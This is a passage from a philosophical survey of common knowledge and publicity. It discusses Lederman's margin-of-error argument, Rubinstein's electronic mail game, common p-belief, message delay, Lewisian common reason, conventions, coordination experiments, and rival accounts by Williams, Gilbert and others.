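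It is less clear that the answer holds if the reasons are less exact. It is hard to see how looking at a mast from across a stage could give Roman good reason to believe that it looks 305 cm tall to Columba rather than 304. Suppose each has reason to believe only that the mast looks the same height to the other, to within 5 cm. (In Lederman's model, people's *beliefs* have this form.) If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, his reasons leave open that it looks 295 cm tall to Columba. If it did, her reasons would leave open that it looks 290 cm tall to him. After 40 such steps, the mast looks 100 cm tall to one of them, whose reasons leave open that it is no taller than that. So they don't have reason of order 41 to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

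Each step of this chain concerns what a person has no good reason to *disbelieve*, so the chain doesn't rely on treating a failure to rule something out as a reason to believe it. Bozdag and Roy could reply that Roman does have reason to disbelieve that the mast looks 295 cm tall to Columba. But the chain works with any positive margin, so they would have to say the same about 299.9 cm.

In an appendix to his dissertation, Lederman also argues directly against common reason to believe. He claims that two people who have read his argument understand so well how imprecise their impressions are that, at some order, they no longer have reason to believe that the tree is taller than 6 inches. As it stands, this moves too quickly from knowledge to reasons, because learning that one lacks some level of knowledge needn't be evidence that anybody has reason to doubt the tree's height. The chain of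 5 cm steps supplies the missing argument, provided that reasons come in ranges and that people can combine them.

Since Roman and Columba are ideal reasoners, the dispute also affects what they believe. Bozdag and Roy emphasise that their answer doesn't rely on anyone failing to form beliefs that they have reason to form. But Cubitt and Sugden derived common *belief* from a basis when everyone believes whatever they have reason to believe and the same basis makes this public. If A is a basis for these facts about the contestants as well as for the height of the mast, Roman and Columba have common belief that the mast is taller than 100 cm, which Lederman denies. So Bozdag and Roy can accept his argument about knowledge, but they have to reject his claim that Roman has no justification for believing that the mast doesn't look slightly shorter to Columba.

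### Weaker reasons, probabilities and rules

One way to do so is to use a weaker notion of reason. The mast's looking 300 cm tall to Roman might be *a* reason for him to believe that it is exactly 300 cm tall, even if it doesn't justify the belief. Bozdag and Roy mention a distinction of this kind in a note, but they interpret the reasons in their model as conclusive. Weak reasons are also so common that they would make too much public. And a reason too weak to justify a belief seems a poor explanation of why Roman should expect Columba to press her button.

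Another option is to say that someone has reason to believe whatever their evidence makes likely enough, for example at least 90% likely. People then needn't be able to combine their reasons. Lederman's original argument requires people to combine what they know, so one might hope that this definition would block it.

Lederman answers with a probabilistic version of the chain. Suppose the contestants have common certainty that, however tall the mast looks to one of them, there is more than a 10% chance that it looks at least 1 cm shorter to the other. A contestant can be 90% confident that the mast is taller than 100 cm only if it looks taller than 100 cm to them. Roman can be 90% confident that Columba has that confidence only if the mast looks taller than 101 cm to Roman. Each further order adds another centimetre, so order 201 requires the mast to look taller than 300 cm, and it fails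 if the mast looks 300 cm tall to either contestant.

This version assumes common *certainty* about the margin. Someone who thinks that people never have common certainty about anything could reject this assumption. Lederman points out that the main arguments for the importance of common p-belief (which replaces certainty with some lower probability p) also assume a great deal of common certainty, so their supporters can't easily object to a little more. A follower of Lewis who doesn't rely on those arguments can object more easily, but would then need another reason to think that probabilities of every order stay high.

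The most promising reply goes back to Cubitt and Sugden, who treat indication as a rule of inference. Let A be the state of affairs in which a mast that plainly towers over the test stands in front of both contestants. Each contestant infers from A that the mast is taller than 100 cm and that the other has reason to believe that A holds. These rules have exceptions, such as a mast so close to the borderline that it plainly towers over the test for one person but not the other. But Roman has no reason to believe that today's mast is an exception, or that Columba has reason to believe that it is. With rules like these, the four conditions hold without anyone having a reason to believe in an exact height, and Bozdag and Roy's point about conditional reasons applies at every order.

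Whether Roman may keep using such rules depends on how much he calculates. Ordinary people who glance at the mast and each other can reasonably rely on a rule that almost never fails. An ideal reasoner who has learned the margin of error from the hosts can work out how likely the exceptions are, and it is less clear that he should keep following the rule at order 201 when the probabilities no longer support it. So this defence of Lewis seems to work better for ordinary viewers of the game show than for the two ideal reasoners on stage.

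## What coordination in games requires

Whether Roman should press his button depends on how likely he thinks Columba is to press hers. Many philosophers and economists have thought that people can rationally take such a risk together only if the relevant facts are common knowledge. Their best-known formal argument uses a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989.

### The electronic mail game

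In the version Lederman presents, two players called Row and Column each choose A or B. A player who chooses A always gets 0. A fair coin determines whether they are playing the good game or the bad game. In the good game, each player gets 1 if both play B, but a player who plays B alone loses 2. In the bad game, anyone who plays B loses 2.

Only Row sees the coin. If it selects the good game, Row's computer sends a message to Column's. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message has the same chance of getting lost, say one in ten, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then learns only how many messages their own computer sent.

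In the good game, B is worth playing only if the other player is at least two-thirds likely to play it, since 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0. Working up from the lowest message counts, we find that nobody is ever that confident:

1. If Row's computer has sent nothing, Row knows that this is the bad game and plays A.
2. If Column's computer has sent nothing, either this is the bad game (probability 0.5) or it is the good game and the first message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The probability of the bad game is therefore 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. B would lose at least 1.73 on average, so Column plays A.
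3. If Row's computer has sent one message, either that message got lost (0.1) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that Column's computer has sent nothing is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and in that case Column plays A. Even if Column would otherwise play B, Row would lose about 0.58 on average by playing B, so Row plays A.
4. If Column's computer has sent one message, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.53 that it got lost. In that case Row's computer has sent only one message, and Row plays A. So Column plays A too.

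The calculation in step 4 applies at every higher count. A player whose last message went unanswered finds it slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the answer was, because an answer is sent only if the message arrives. A more reliable network doesn't help, since the probability that the message was lost stays above 1/2 however small the loss rate is.

The message counts have the same structure as Ann and Bob's consecutive numbers, so after 20 messages there are 19 levels of mutual knowledge that this is the good game, yet both players still choose A. If they had common certainty that it was the good game, they could rationally both play B. Many philosophers have concluded that common knowledge, or at least common certainty, matters for coordination in general.

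Lederman gives two reasons to resist this conclusion. First, the result depends on the number of messages being unlimited. Rubinstein observed that the players can rationally coordinate on B if the exchange must stop at some fixed number, and everyday communication always has such a limit. Second, most people think it would be reasonable to play B after 20 messages. The induction assumes common certainty that both players are rational, meaning that they maximise their expected payoff, so we could reject that assumption instead. The game would then be evidence against using common certainty to explain what people do.

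### Why one message is better than twenty

Now suppose the computers don't reply. In the good game, Row's computer sends one message, and it arrives nine times out of ten. Let Row play B whenever the message goes out, and let Column play B only if it arrives.

Neither player can do better by changing plan. Row is 90% sure that Column will play B, so B pays Row 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average, compared with 0 for A. If the message arrives, Column knows that Row will play B and earns 1 by doing the same. If nothing arrives, Column is 91% sure that this is the bad game and plays A. These plans therefore form an *equilibrium*, and the players coordinate on B in 90% of good games. (Always playing A is an equilibrium too, so the argument shows only that coordination is possible.)

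The players now have less mutual knowledge than before. When the message arrives, both know that this is the good game, but Row doesn't know that Column knows, so level 2 fails. The automatic replies add levels of knowledge but make coordination impossible, so the number of levels can't be what matters in this game.

### Common p-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better measure in 1989. Someone *p-believes* an event if she gives it a probability of at least p. An event is *p-evident* if everyone p-believes it whenever it occurs. A fact is *common p-belief* when some p-evident event occurs and, whenever that event occurs, everyone p-believes the fact. This definition replaces knowledge with p-belief in the definition by self-evident events.

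In the game with one message, the message's arrival is 0.9-evident. When the message arrives, Column is certain that it has, and Row gives this a probability of 0.9. Both are certain that this is the good game, so it is common 0.9-belief that the game is good. B requires only two-thirds confidence, so it is safe enough to play.

In the game with automatic replies, any event that could support common p-belief in the good game has a lowest message count at which it occurs. At that count, one player can't rule out the count just below, and gives the event a probability of at most 9/19, or about 0.47. So the good game is never common p-belief for p above 9/19. It becomes common p-belief at p = 9/19 as soon as the first message arrives, and further messages don't raise that level.

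The payoffs matter because they determine how confident a player must be that the other will play B. If the penalty for playing B alone were 0.5 instead of 2, B would require only one-third confidence. Row could then play B after sending one message and Column could play it after receiving one, even with the automatic replies. The sailboat game requires even less confidence, because the penalty for pressing alone is only a tenth of the prize. Lederman also reports that, with the payoffs unchanged, players may coordinate on B after finitely many messages if they have only common p-belief, for suitable p, that the game is as described and that both are rational.

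Lewis's definition fits these results if we again count 90% likelihood as reason to believe. Let A be the arrival of the single message. Both players have reason to believe A, and A indicates to each that the other does too and that this is the good game. So there is Lewisian common knowledge of the good game, although iterated knowledge fails at level 2. With automatic replies, no basis meets even a two-thirds standard, because if one did, the event that both players have reason to believe in it would be two-thirds-evident. The players can coordinate exactly when there is a Lewisian basis of the right strength.

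### When iterated belief comes apart from common belief

Unlike levels of knowledge, levels of p-belief don't split into chains that go through one person at a time. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, therefore distinguishes common p-belief from *iterated p-belief*, which consists of all chains of the form "Row p-believes that Column p-believes that Row p-believes the fact".

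His example has six equally likely states. Row recognises states 3 and 4 but can't tell 1 from 2, or 5 from 6. Column can tell only whether the state is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}. The fact E is true in states 1, 2 and 3. Let p be 0.6 and the actual state be 3.

| Claim | True in states | Column's probability for it at state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |
| Row 0.6-believes E | 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 |
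| Row 0.6-believes that Column 0.6-believes E | 3, 4 | 2/3 |
| Both of the last two claims | 3 | 1/3 |

Column 0.6-believes each of the first three claims, and longer chains produce no new events, so every chain holds at state 3 and E is iterated 0.6-belief there. But Column doesn't 0.6-believe the last two claims *together*. Both players 0.6-believe E in states 1 and 3, but state 3 is the only state where both 0.6-believe that they both 0.6-believe E. Column gives state 3 a probability of 1/3, so the next level of mutual belief holds in no state, and E is not common 0.6-belief.

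Lederman's point that the iterated and fixed-point definitions differ for probabilities below 1 depends on what we iterate. The iterated definition is weaker only if we use chains that go through one person at a time. If each level is instead "both p-believe that the previous level holds", Morris's version of Monderer and Samet's theorem shows that all the levels together are equivalent to the definition by p-evident events. Kajii and Morris's *Common p-Belief* (1997) extends the theorem to cases where people may receive any of uncountably many signals.

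Iterated p-belief and common p-belief can differ greatly. Morris constructs models in which a fact is almost always iterated 0.999-belief but is never common 0.501-belief. A gap of that size requires at least nine states, and his construction uses about 5 × 10¹³²¹³. His models prove that no high value of p makes the two notions agree in general, but a model with so many states is weak evidence that they often differ in practice.

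Which notion we need depends on the question:

- *Equilibrium* depends on common p-belief, with p set by the payoffs. In a game where each player may have a private reason to play safe, the risky action is part of an equilibrium only where common p-belief in the good payoffs holds. Iterated p-belief isn't enough, even with p close to 1.
- *Best-response dynamics* depend on iterated p-belief. Suppose that players keep fixed plans for many rounds, learn how their plans do against each other, and then both switch to the best reply. Row's new plan depends on what Row believes about Column's old plan, which in turn depended on what Column believed about Row's, and this produces exactly the chains through one person at a time. Morris admits that he chose this particular process to get an exact match rather than because it is especially convincing.
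- *Agreement* requires only *weak* common p-belief, which means that the fact would be common p-belief if people ignored some of their information, or is so already. If it is weak common p-belief that two people with the same prior probabilities disagree about the probability of something, their figures can differ by at most 2(1 − p). With p at 0.95, for example, they can differ by at most 0.1.

More information can lower common p-belief, as the automatic replies do. The weak notion allows for this by letting people ignore information, which is harmless if we want to know how far two people's opinions can differ. But Row can't ignore the replies when planning, because Column may be relying on them.

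### Messages that take time

In the mail game, messages get lost. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses found in 1990 that delay can prevent iterated common knowledge even when every message is sure to arrive.

Suppose Alice sends Bob a message saying "yes" or "no". It takes one or two seconds to arrive, and Bob doesn't know when she sent it. Two seconds after sending it, Alice knows that Bob knows the answer. But Bob may have only just received it. In that case, he can't rule out that Alice sent it one second ago and that she doesn't yet know it has arrived. So Alice doesn't know that Bob knows that she knows that he knows the answer. One second later she does know this, but she doesn't know that Bob knows she does. More levels of knowledge hold as time passes, but never all of them.

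Once a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, and before then nobody does. So everyone has to find out at exactly the same moment, which almost never happens. On a video call, the connection delays each person's picture by a slightly different amount, so by the strict definition nothing anyone says becomes common knowledge. Even two people shaking hands on a deal process what they see at slightly different speeds. Economists call this a paradox, because people on a video call clearly can rely on what somebody said ten minutes ago.

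In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Yannai Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition to refer to events in each person's life rather than a single moment. A fact is common knowledge between Alice as she sends the message and Bob as he receives it if Alice knows when she sends it that Bob will know when he receives it that Alice knew the fact when she sent it, and so on without end. If people's knowledge doesn't change over time, this is the same as the usual definition.

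For common knowledge in this sense, the two events must *co-occur*, which means that if either happens, the other does too, though not necessarily around the same time. If a carrier pigeon always arrives but takes between seven and eight hours, its note is common knowledge between the sender when she releases the bird and the recipient when it lands.

The paper tests the definition on two generals who want to attack a city together at sundown. Each must start preparing at least an hour before. Around noon, the first general learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who will reach the second in one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock. Ordinary common knowledge won't arise before sundown, so if they waited for it they would miss the attack. But the first general can start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when the emissary arrives, and these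 plans form an equilibrium.

The paper concedes that nobody needs an epistemic theory to find that plan, but its result also covers cases where we don't know how the generals communicate. If failed attacks and wasted preparations bring infinite losses, then for a large class of ways of communicating, an equilibrium in which both attack exists exactly when there are two events, one for each general, such that as these events occur it is common knowledge between the generals that conditions will be good and that both events leave enough time. If the losses are finite, common p-belief with the same change in timing replaces common knowledge.

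This seems to be a good solution to the problem of delay. It doesn't solve the problem of lost messages, and according to the paper it isn't meant to, because people in the mail game lack the benefits of common knowledge as well as the formal property. It also doesn't help with the sailboat, where the contestants are unsure about what each other sees, not about when.

### Common reasoning about rationality

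The players in these games have to know something about each other as well as the payoffs. Game theorists usually assume it is common knowledge that all the players are rational. Aumann modelled this in 1987 with a set of states. He specified each player's information and choice in each state, and required every choice to maximise that player's expected payoff. Since everyone is rational in every state, their rationality is common knowledge.

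Cubitt and Sugden's complaint that Aumann's models leave out people's reasoning applies here too. The model divides strategies into those that somebody plays in some state and those that nobody ever plays, but it gives no argument by which the players themselves could work out which strategies belong to which group.

This matters when players are cautious. Here, a cautious player maximises expected payoff, treats the others' choices as independent, and gives some probability to every choice that would be rational for someone else, and only to those. Two drivers meet on an old three-lane road, where the middle lane is for overtaking in both directions. Each is equally happy to stay in lane or to overtake safely, but they crash if both pull out. In every model of Aumann's kind with cautious players, one driver pulls out in some states and the other never does. But the drivers' positions are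 alike, so they can't work out from their shared rationality which of them may overtake.

Another of Cubitt and Sugden's games has no such model. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel, and each can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. Otherwise they don't mind where they eat.

1. Suppose that it is rational for Tom to eat in the restaurant. Harry must allow for this, so he stays in his room. Dick is then safe in the restaurant, so it is rational for him to go. But Tom must allow for that, so it isn't rational for Tom to go after all.
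2. Suppose that it isn't rational for Tom to eat in the restaurant. Harry is then safe there, so it is rational for him to go. Dick must allow for this and stays in his room. But then Tom is safe in the restaurant, so it is rational for him to go after all.

In Cubitt and Sugden's Lewisian alternative, each player has private reasoning, and all players accept a core of *common reason* and attribute it to one another. The players have common reason to believe whatever can be derived within this core. If common reason includes a standard of rational choice, we can trace step by step how the players work out what that standard allows.

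Common reason may then establish that a strategy is rational, that it isn't, or neither. Eating in one's room is always rational, since it can't go wrong. Going to the restaurant must be a case where neither is established. The three guests are in the same position, so anything common reason established about going for one of them would hold for all three. If going were established as rational, caution would rule it out. If it were established as irrational, the restaurant would be safe, and going would be rational. Cubitt and Sugden prove that models of this kind are consistent for every game and every coherent standard of rationality.

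Their point about Aumann's model seems right. A set of states must assign the restaurant one status or the other, whereas a line of reasoning can fail to settle the matter. Other theorists have avoided some of these paradoxes by using common p-belief or more complicated probabilities, but these approaches don't represent the players' reasoning either. The disadvantage of the Lewisian model is that it sometimes gives the players no recommendation. Tom still has to eat somewhere, and he can conclude from common reason only that his room is safe.

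### Do conventions need common knowledge?

Lewis developed his definition for a theory of convention. On his account, people in a recurring situation can coordinate in several ways, such as by all driving on the left or all driving on the right. Once they have coordinated, the precedent makes one solution stand out, so they expect one another to repeat it. A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to do so if the others do. Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge.

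He adds it to exclude cases in which people coordinate while misunderstanding one another. Suppose every driver keeps right because she expects the others to, but believes that the others do so out of blind habit and would keep right whatever anyone else did. These drivers behave as we do, but Lewis denies that they have a convention.

The example supports a weaker claim than his conclusion. The drivers are mistaken about one another's reasons, and a few correct second-order beliefs would fix the problem. One could invent similar mistakes at higher orders, as with the whispering professor, but it is much less clear that a misunderstanding at the sixth order would stop a rule of the road from being a convention.

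The economist Ken Binmore thinks that common knowledge doesn't belong in the definition of convention. He argues that hardly anything could become common knowledge in a large society on Aumann's account, yet large societies are full of conventions. *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013) reports that he and others who explain conventions by evolution deny that common knowledge is needed to sustain them. If nearly everybody drives on the right, doing so is each driver's best choice, and drivers who learn by trial and error will continue to do it without considering what others think.

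His argument about large societies works better against iterated knowledge than against Lewis's definition. One driver who might not have heard of the rule is enough to start a chain of possibilities, but years of shared traffic can still give everyone reason to expect others to keep right and to suppose that others have the same reason. The evolutionary argument applies to both definitions. It can explain how coordination persists even among corals, which release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon and presumably have no reasons to believe anything. Lewis could reply that corals don't have conventions. That seems correct, but then common knowledge only helps distinguish conventions from other regularities and doesn't explain why people keep driving on the right.

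Sillari's objection is partly experimental. He and his colleagues think their results support the view that conventions needn't be common knowledge.

### Experiments on public and private advice

Devetag and colleagues had 90 students in Rome play a game in pairs, with new partners in each of 13 rounds. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. If a round was drawn for payment, players earned 13 euros each if both had chosen 7, and 7 euros each if both had chosen 1. A player who chose 7 when their partner chose 1 earned only 1 euro. Both players therefore do best if they both choose 7, but choosing 1 is safe.

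After three rounds, the experimenters advised most of the students to choose 7 and varied how they gave the advice:

| Treatment | How students received the advice | Both chose 7, rounds 4–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No advice | 13.8% |
| Level 1 | On each student's own screen | 27.3% |
| Level 2 | On screen, then passed between partners, with confirmation | 52% |
| Common knowledge | Read aloud to the whole room | 28.8% |

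A public announcement did no better than private advice, and passing the advice between partners did best, although the experimenters had expected coordination to rise with each level of knowledge. Passing the advice may have worked best because students who sent their partner the message "We suggest you to pick number 7" felt they had made a promise. The experimenters therefore ran another treatment that made clear the advice came only from them. Most of the benefit of passing advice disappeared, and the results no longer differed significantly from those with the public announcement.

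This is weaker evidence against common knowledge than it looks. Only 18 students heard the public announcement, and they heard it once, while the other groups saw the advice again before every round. In the round just after the announcement, 60% of those who had heard it chose 7, compared with 80% of those who had exchanged messages. The private treatment also probably gave students more than level 1. Their forecasts suggest that they assumed everyone else had received the same advice. They didn't *know* this, but they had good reason to believe it, which is all Lewis's definition requires. The payoffs were public in every treatment, so the experiment varied only what students knew about the advice.

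Devetag and colleagues review earlier experiments with larger groups, which gave different results. In one, players received advice from previous players. Groups settled on the best outcome only when somebody also read the advice aloud. When each player got it on paper, with a statement that everyone had the same sheet, groups ended up with the worst one. Devetag and colleagues point out that the sheet should produce every level of knowledge too, unless players doubt that the others have read it carefully. Common p-belief measures this kind of doubt, so a difference in p seems to explain the result better than a difference in the number of levels.

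Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker found that publicity had a large effect in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played a butcher or a baker, who could each work alone for a small, certain profit or try to earn more by making hot dogs and buns together. Some learned privately that conditions were good for working together. Others also learned that their partner knew this, or that their partner knew that they knew. A final group heard it over a loudspeaker.

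In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas says that about 15% of people tried to work together when they had private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives about 10% for private knowledge and just under half for the two kinds of shared knowledge. The researchers conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that entitles them to coordinate.

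The results may differ from the Roman ones because the announcements were about different things. The butcher and the baker, like Row and Column, learned whether working together would pay at all, while the students already knew their payoffs.

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested whether people can tell common knowledge from a finite number of levels of shared knowledge. Their three experiments, with 802 participants, used a game in which the best outcome required a fact to be common knowledge, but knowledge of the fact could only reach a finite level. Even at quite low levels, players acted as if they had common knowledge and lost money as a result. So people don't reliably follow the cautious reasoning that makes Row and Column play A.

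The newest study, *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, measures what people think others know, not whether they coordinate. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) gave 60 participants stories such as one about two neighbours, Edward and Sally, and a car crash. When the two saw the crash together, participants were on average 87.7% confident that Edward was thinking about it, 76.2% confident that he had a belief with two embedded layers ("Sally knows I'm aware of the car crash"), and 72.5% confident that he had one with six.

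The researchers also asked about a sentence with 18 layers, which nobody could follow. Participants chose between three imaginary commentators. The first thought that such beliefs were justified however long the sentence, the second thought they weren't, and the third thought there was no way to tell. After a public event, 63.3% chose the first, compared with 23.3% when only Sally knew that they both knew. In a second study with cartoon videos and 57 participants, the figures were 89.5% when the event was public and 17.5% when each character saw it privately.

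These results suggest that people can get from a public event to any level of the series without working through the levels below. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as a finite, "fixed point" representation of common knowledge. The results also fit Lewis's account, in which each order of reasons comes from the same basis. But they are evidence about how people *recognise* common knowledge. A defender of the iterated definition can accept that people use public events as a shortcut to the series and still maintain that the series is what makes something common knowledge.

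None of these designs separates the definitions, because they compare public information with private information, and all the definitions predict a difference between the two. The loudspeaker and the crash meet Lewis's conditions, and in the usual models they also produce iterated and fixed-point common knowledge. The private messages produce knowledge only up to some finite level and, if people take them at face value, give no basis for common knowledge in Lewis's sense.

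Rubinstein's game suggests a better test. One group could play the good and bad games with a single message that arrives 90% of the time, and another could play them with automatic replies. The replies should help coordination if it depends on how many levels of knowledge people have, and hurt it if it depends on common p-belief or on a Lewisian basis with reasons of the same strength. A mistaken announcement, like the one at the railway station, would distinguish Lewis's definition from those that require knowledge. If the loudspeaker wrongly reported that conditions were good, the butcher and the baker would presumably still turn up with hot dogs and buns.

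## Which definition best captures publicity

When a professor announces to her class that she grew up in Maine, the fact becomes public, but it doesn't if she whispers it to each student. A theory of publicity has to explain this difference. It should also allow information to be public among people with limited minds and imperfect hearing, such as diners who overhear a quarrel. It should help explain why people can act together and identify what in their situation makes a fact public. Finally, it should settle whether something false can be public, such as a wrong platform number announced over a station loudspeaker, and whether something unnoticed can be, such as a notice in a café that neither of the two customers has read.

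These demands assume that the standard examples of publicity have something important in common, which Lederman doubts. Listening to a conversation and looking around on a casual walk are very different activities, and once we give up iterated common knowledge, he sees little reason to expect the same pattern of attitudes in both. He also thinks past experience can explain coordination. People walking towards each other rarely collide, and neighbours passing the soup at dinner rarely drop it. Roman can conclude from many such cases that Columba will press her button, much as people can usually work out how to use an unfamiliar doorknob, even if it is hard to say how they do it.

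In its first form, this explanation still relies on publicity, because people have learned that others do their part when it is *public* that this is best for everyone. Lederman thinks that some other similarity between situations could replace publicity here, and that finding the right one is a matter for empirical research. His doubt is also specifically about psychology. The quarrel, the carnival and the sailboat might share no special state of mind and still be alike as situations, and Lewis locates publicity in the situation.

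### Iterated knowledge for ideal reasoners

The Default Position identifies publicity with iterated common knowledge. This explains the whispers simply, because each whisper leaves some level of knowledge missing. But it also requires ordinary people to have every level whenever information is public among them, so most writers prefer a weaker thesis, which applies only to people who have public information that they are ideal reasoners. Among such people, whatever else is public is iterated common knowledge.

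The whispering case also supports this thesis. If we made the students perfect reasoners and publicly told them so, whispered information would still not be public, whereas after an announcement they could work out any number of levels of knowledge. The difference between the two cases therefore seems to lie in the students' evidence rather than their reasoning ability.

Lederman shows how a theory can satisfy the thesis without mentioning levels. He considers the "scene" at Heal's first dinner, which includes the quarrel and the fact that both diners are paying attention, but perhaps not the colour of the waiters' shoes. Suppose the scene entails that there is a quarrel and that both diners know the scene obtains. The scene is then a self-evident event that implies the quarrel. If the diners also know whatever follows from what they know, they have every level of knowledge of the quarrel.

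If Lederman is right, the sailboat is a counterexample to the thesis, because perfect reasoning doesn't give Roman perfect eyesight. The station loudspeaker is another problem for the thesis, because however well the passengers reason, they can't know that the train leaves from platform 4 when it leaves from platform 7. Anyone who thinks that the wrong platform number is public must therefore replace the thesis about knowledge with a similar one about belief. Lederman counts Lewis among those who accept some form of the thesis, but Lewis's definition covers false announcements, so Lewis can accept at most the version about belief.

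Margaret Gilbert defines common knowledge partly in terms of idealised people. A fact is common knowledge in a group when it is open, at every level, to the members' smooth-reasoner counterparts, and the real members are aware that it is open in this way. The levels include transfinite ones. For knowledge, they stop changing at the greatest fixed point, so her condition on the counterparts amounts to fixed-point common knowledge among them. Her condition on the real people excludes the café notice, since neither customer is aware of anything about it. Two diners probably have no view about transfinite levels, but Gilbert could reply that people recognise openness without knowing its definition. The sailboat remains a problem for her, because the counterparts see only what the contestants see.

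In *Three views of common knowledge*, Barwise prefers the fixed-point definition. Its main attraction is that when information is public, the fact that it is public is also public. If the quarrel is out in the open, for example, both diners know that it is. This feature is written directly into the equation, but that doesn't explain why public information should have it.

### Taking things for granted together

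Williams (2021), in *Publicity and Common Commitment to Believe*, tries to derive the feature from the role that public information plays in decisions. If you are driving towards a side street where another car is waiting, you can predict what its driver will do by imagining the situation from her point of view. As you do this, you hold some facts fixed, such as that the road is dry. You don't hold fixed that you are distracted by a philosophical puzzle, since she has no reason to believe that. Williams defines *treating a fact as public* as holding it fixed both when thinking about the world and when taking anyone else's point of view.

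His three main assumptions are that anyone who treats a fact as public believes it, that treating it as public is a mistake unless everyone in the group does the same, and that treating a fact as public is the same as believing that it is public.

Suppose it is public between the drivers that the road is dry. Then it is correct to believe that this is public, so it is also correct to treat it as public, which requires both drivers to treat it that way. Both therefore believe that the road is dry, and both believe that this is public. In the notation of the fixed-point definitions, with M(X) now meaning that everyone *believes* X, let F be the event that the road is dry and P the event that F is public. Williams has derived P ⊆ M(F) and P ⊆ M(P). If people believe the conjunction of two things they believe, P is self-supporting, so he has given an argument for the loop that is simply built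 into Barwise's equation.

Williams says that people are *committed* to believing whatever follows, by reasoning alone, from something they believe. Both drivers believe that the road's dryness is public, and if it is public, then both believe the road is dry. So both are committed to believing that both believe it. That commitment also follows from the dryness being public, so both are committed to believing that both are so committed, and so on. Williams calls the whole series *common commitment to believe*. To have it, each driver needs only one belief about publicity, rather than infinitely many beliefs, and that one is no harder to form than the belief that a late meeting is annoying everyone in the room.

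Using further assumptions, Williams argues that a fact is public exactly when it is true and everyone in the group believes that it is public, or P = F ∩ M(P). This equation, like Barwise's, can have several solutions, including the empty event. Williams excludes the smaller ones by arguing separately that anything true and commonly believed is public.

Williams's condition seems too easy to meet. Suppose that two friends in different towns each wake up convinced, for no reason, that it is public between them that it will rain, and it does rain. By this condition, the rain was public between them, although they had not communicated and neither had any evidence. Lewis's definition gives the better answer, that it was not public, because neither friend has reason to believe that a basis holds. Williams could reply that the friends would successfully act on their conviction, for instance by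 both staying away from a planned picnic. This shows that groundless beliefs can help people coordinate, as public information does, but it is hard to see what is out in the open between the friends.

Williams is more convincing about falsehoods. Suppose some friends take it for granted that Boris Johnson is prime minister, and a coup removes him without their hearing of it. In one sense, it is then no longer public among them that he is prime minister, since they are now wrong to rely on it. But to explain what they do, an outsider still has to say what they take for granted about one another. Williams defines a second notion of publicity for this purpose, which doesn't require what is public to be true. In this sense, the wrong platform number is public in the station, which explains why the whole crowd walks to platform 4.

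Williams also notices that whether something is public can depend on how we describe the group. Alice may believe that everyone in the room heard an explosion without realising that the only other person there is Bob. The explosion can then be public among the people in the room even though Alice has no belief about Bob in particular. Theories of convention need this flexibility, because drivers know most other drivers only as "whoever else is on the road".

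### Common knowledge for a different kind of person

Sbardolini accepts that ordinary people never have common knowledge and reserves it for ideally rational people, who he thinks are not ignorant of one another's minds. For the rest of us, he takes up Lederman's conjecture that a few levels of knowledge about one another's knowledge are enough to describe the effects of public information in many scientific applications. When two pedestrians trying to pass each other keep stepping the same way, they lack knowledge at some low level.

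This raises the question of how ideally rational people relate to us. Sbardolini prefers a comparison with boiling water, which physicists explain by assuming that a teapot contains infinitely many molecules. He rejects the view that ideally rational people are simplified versions of us, as a frictionless plane is a simplified version of a table top. As friction decreases, a sliding object behaves more and more like one on a frictionless plane. But in the electronic mail game, adding levels of knowledge brings the players no closer to coordinating, and only common knowledge makes the difference. On one reading he offers, common knowledge explains how coordination is *possible*, without describing how people actually achieve it.

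However, the jump in the mail game seems to come from measuring closeness to common certainty by counting levels. In the version with a single message and no replies, the players coordinate in 90% of good games if the message arrives 90% of the time, and in 99% if it arrives 99% of the time. As the message becomes more reliable, their behaviour approaches what common certainty would produce. So common certainty can be a simplification of our situation if we measure closeness by probability instead.

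His proposal is also more useful for models of coordination than for an account of publicity. If ordinary people have only a few levels, then private messages that establish those levels give them as much as an announcement does. A defender of finite levels can accept this but must still explain which level matters and why.

### Joint attention as basic

Another group of theories starts from joint attention. The philosopher John Campbell treats it as a basic kind of experience, in which the other person figures as someone attending to the object with you. This group also includes Nagel's shared state of knowing, which unites people through eye contact and similar processes. A post on the Brains blog, *Common Knowledge and Experience in Social Space*, goes further and suggests that we may be unable to know a perceptual fact at all if we can't know it in common.

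These theories fit the case of the parents watching their child's first steps well. They don't require a series of beliefs, and infants attend to things together with adults long before they can follow a sentence with several nested attitudes. The theories also imply the expected answer about the sailboat, because Lederman's chain starts from what each contestant knows separately about the other.

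If Williams is right that anything true and commonly believed is public, then publicity doesn't require joint attention, since people can have common beliefs about things they have never attended to together. His argument won't persuade anyone who rejects that premise, but examples also suggest that joint attention isn't necessary. Two colleagues who have exchanged letters for years may have a great deal of public information without ever having met. Saying that they jointly attend to the letters would stretch the notion of joint attention a long way, since they read them in different places and at different times.

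If joint attention is instead one source of publicity among several, it fits easily into Lewis's theory as a kind of basis. Lewis's followers and Campbell's would then agree about which visible facts are public but disagree about whether anything more fundamental explains why they are public.

### Lewis's account in terms of probability

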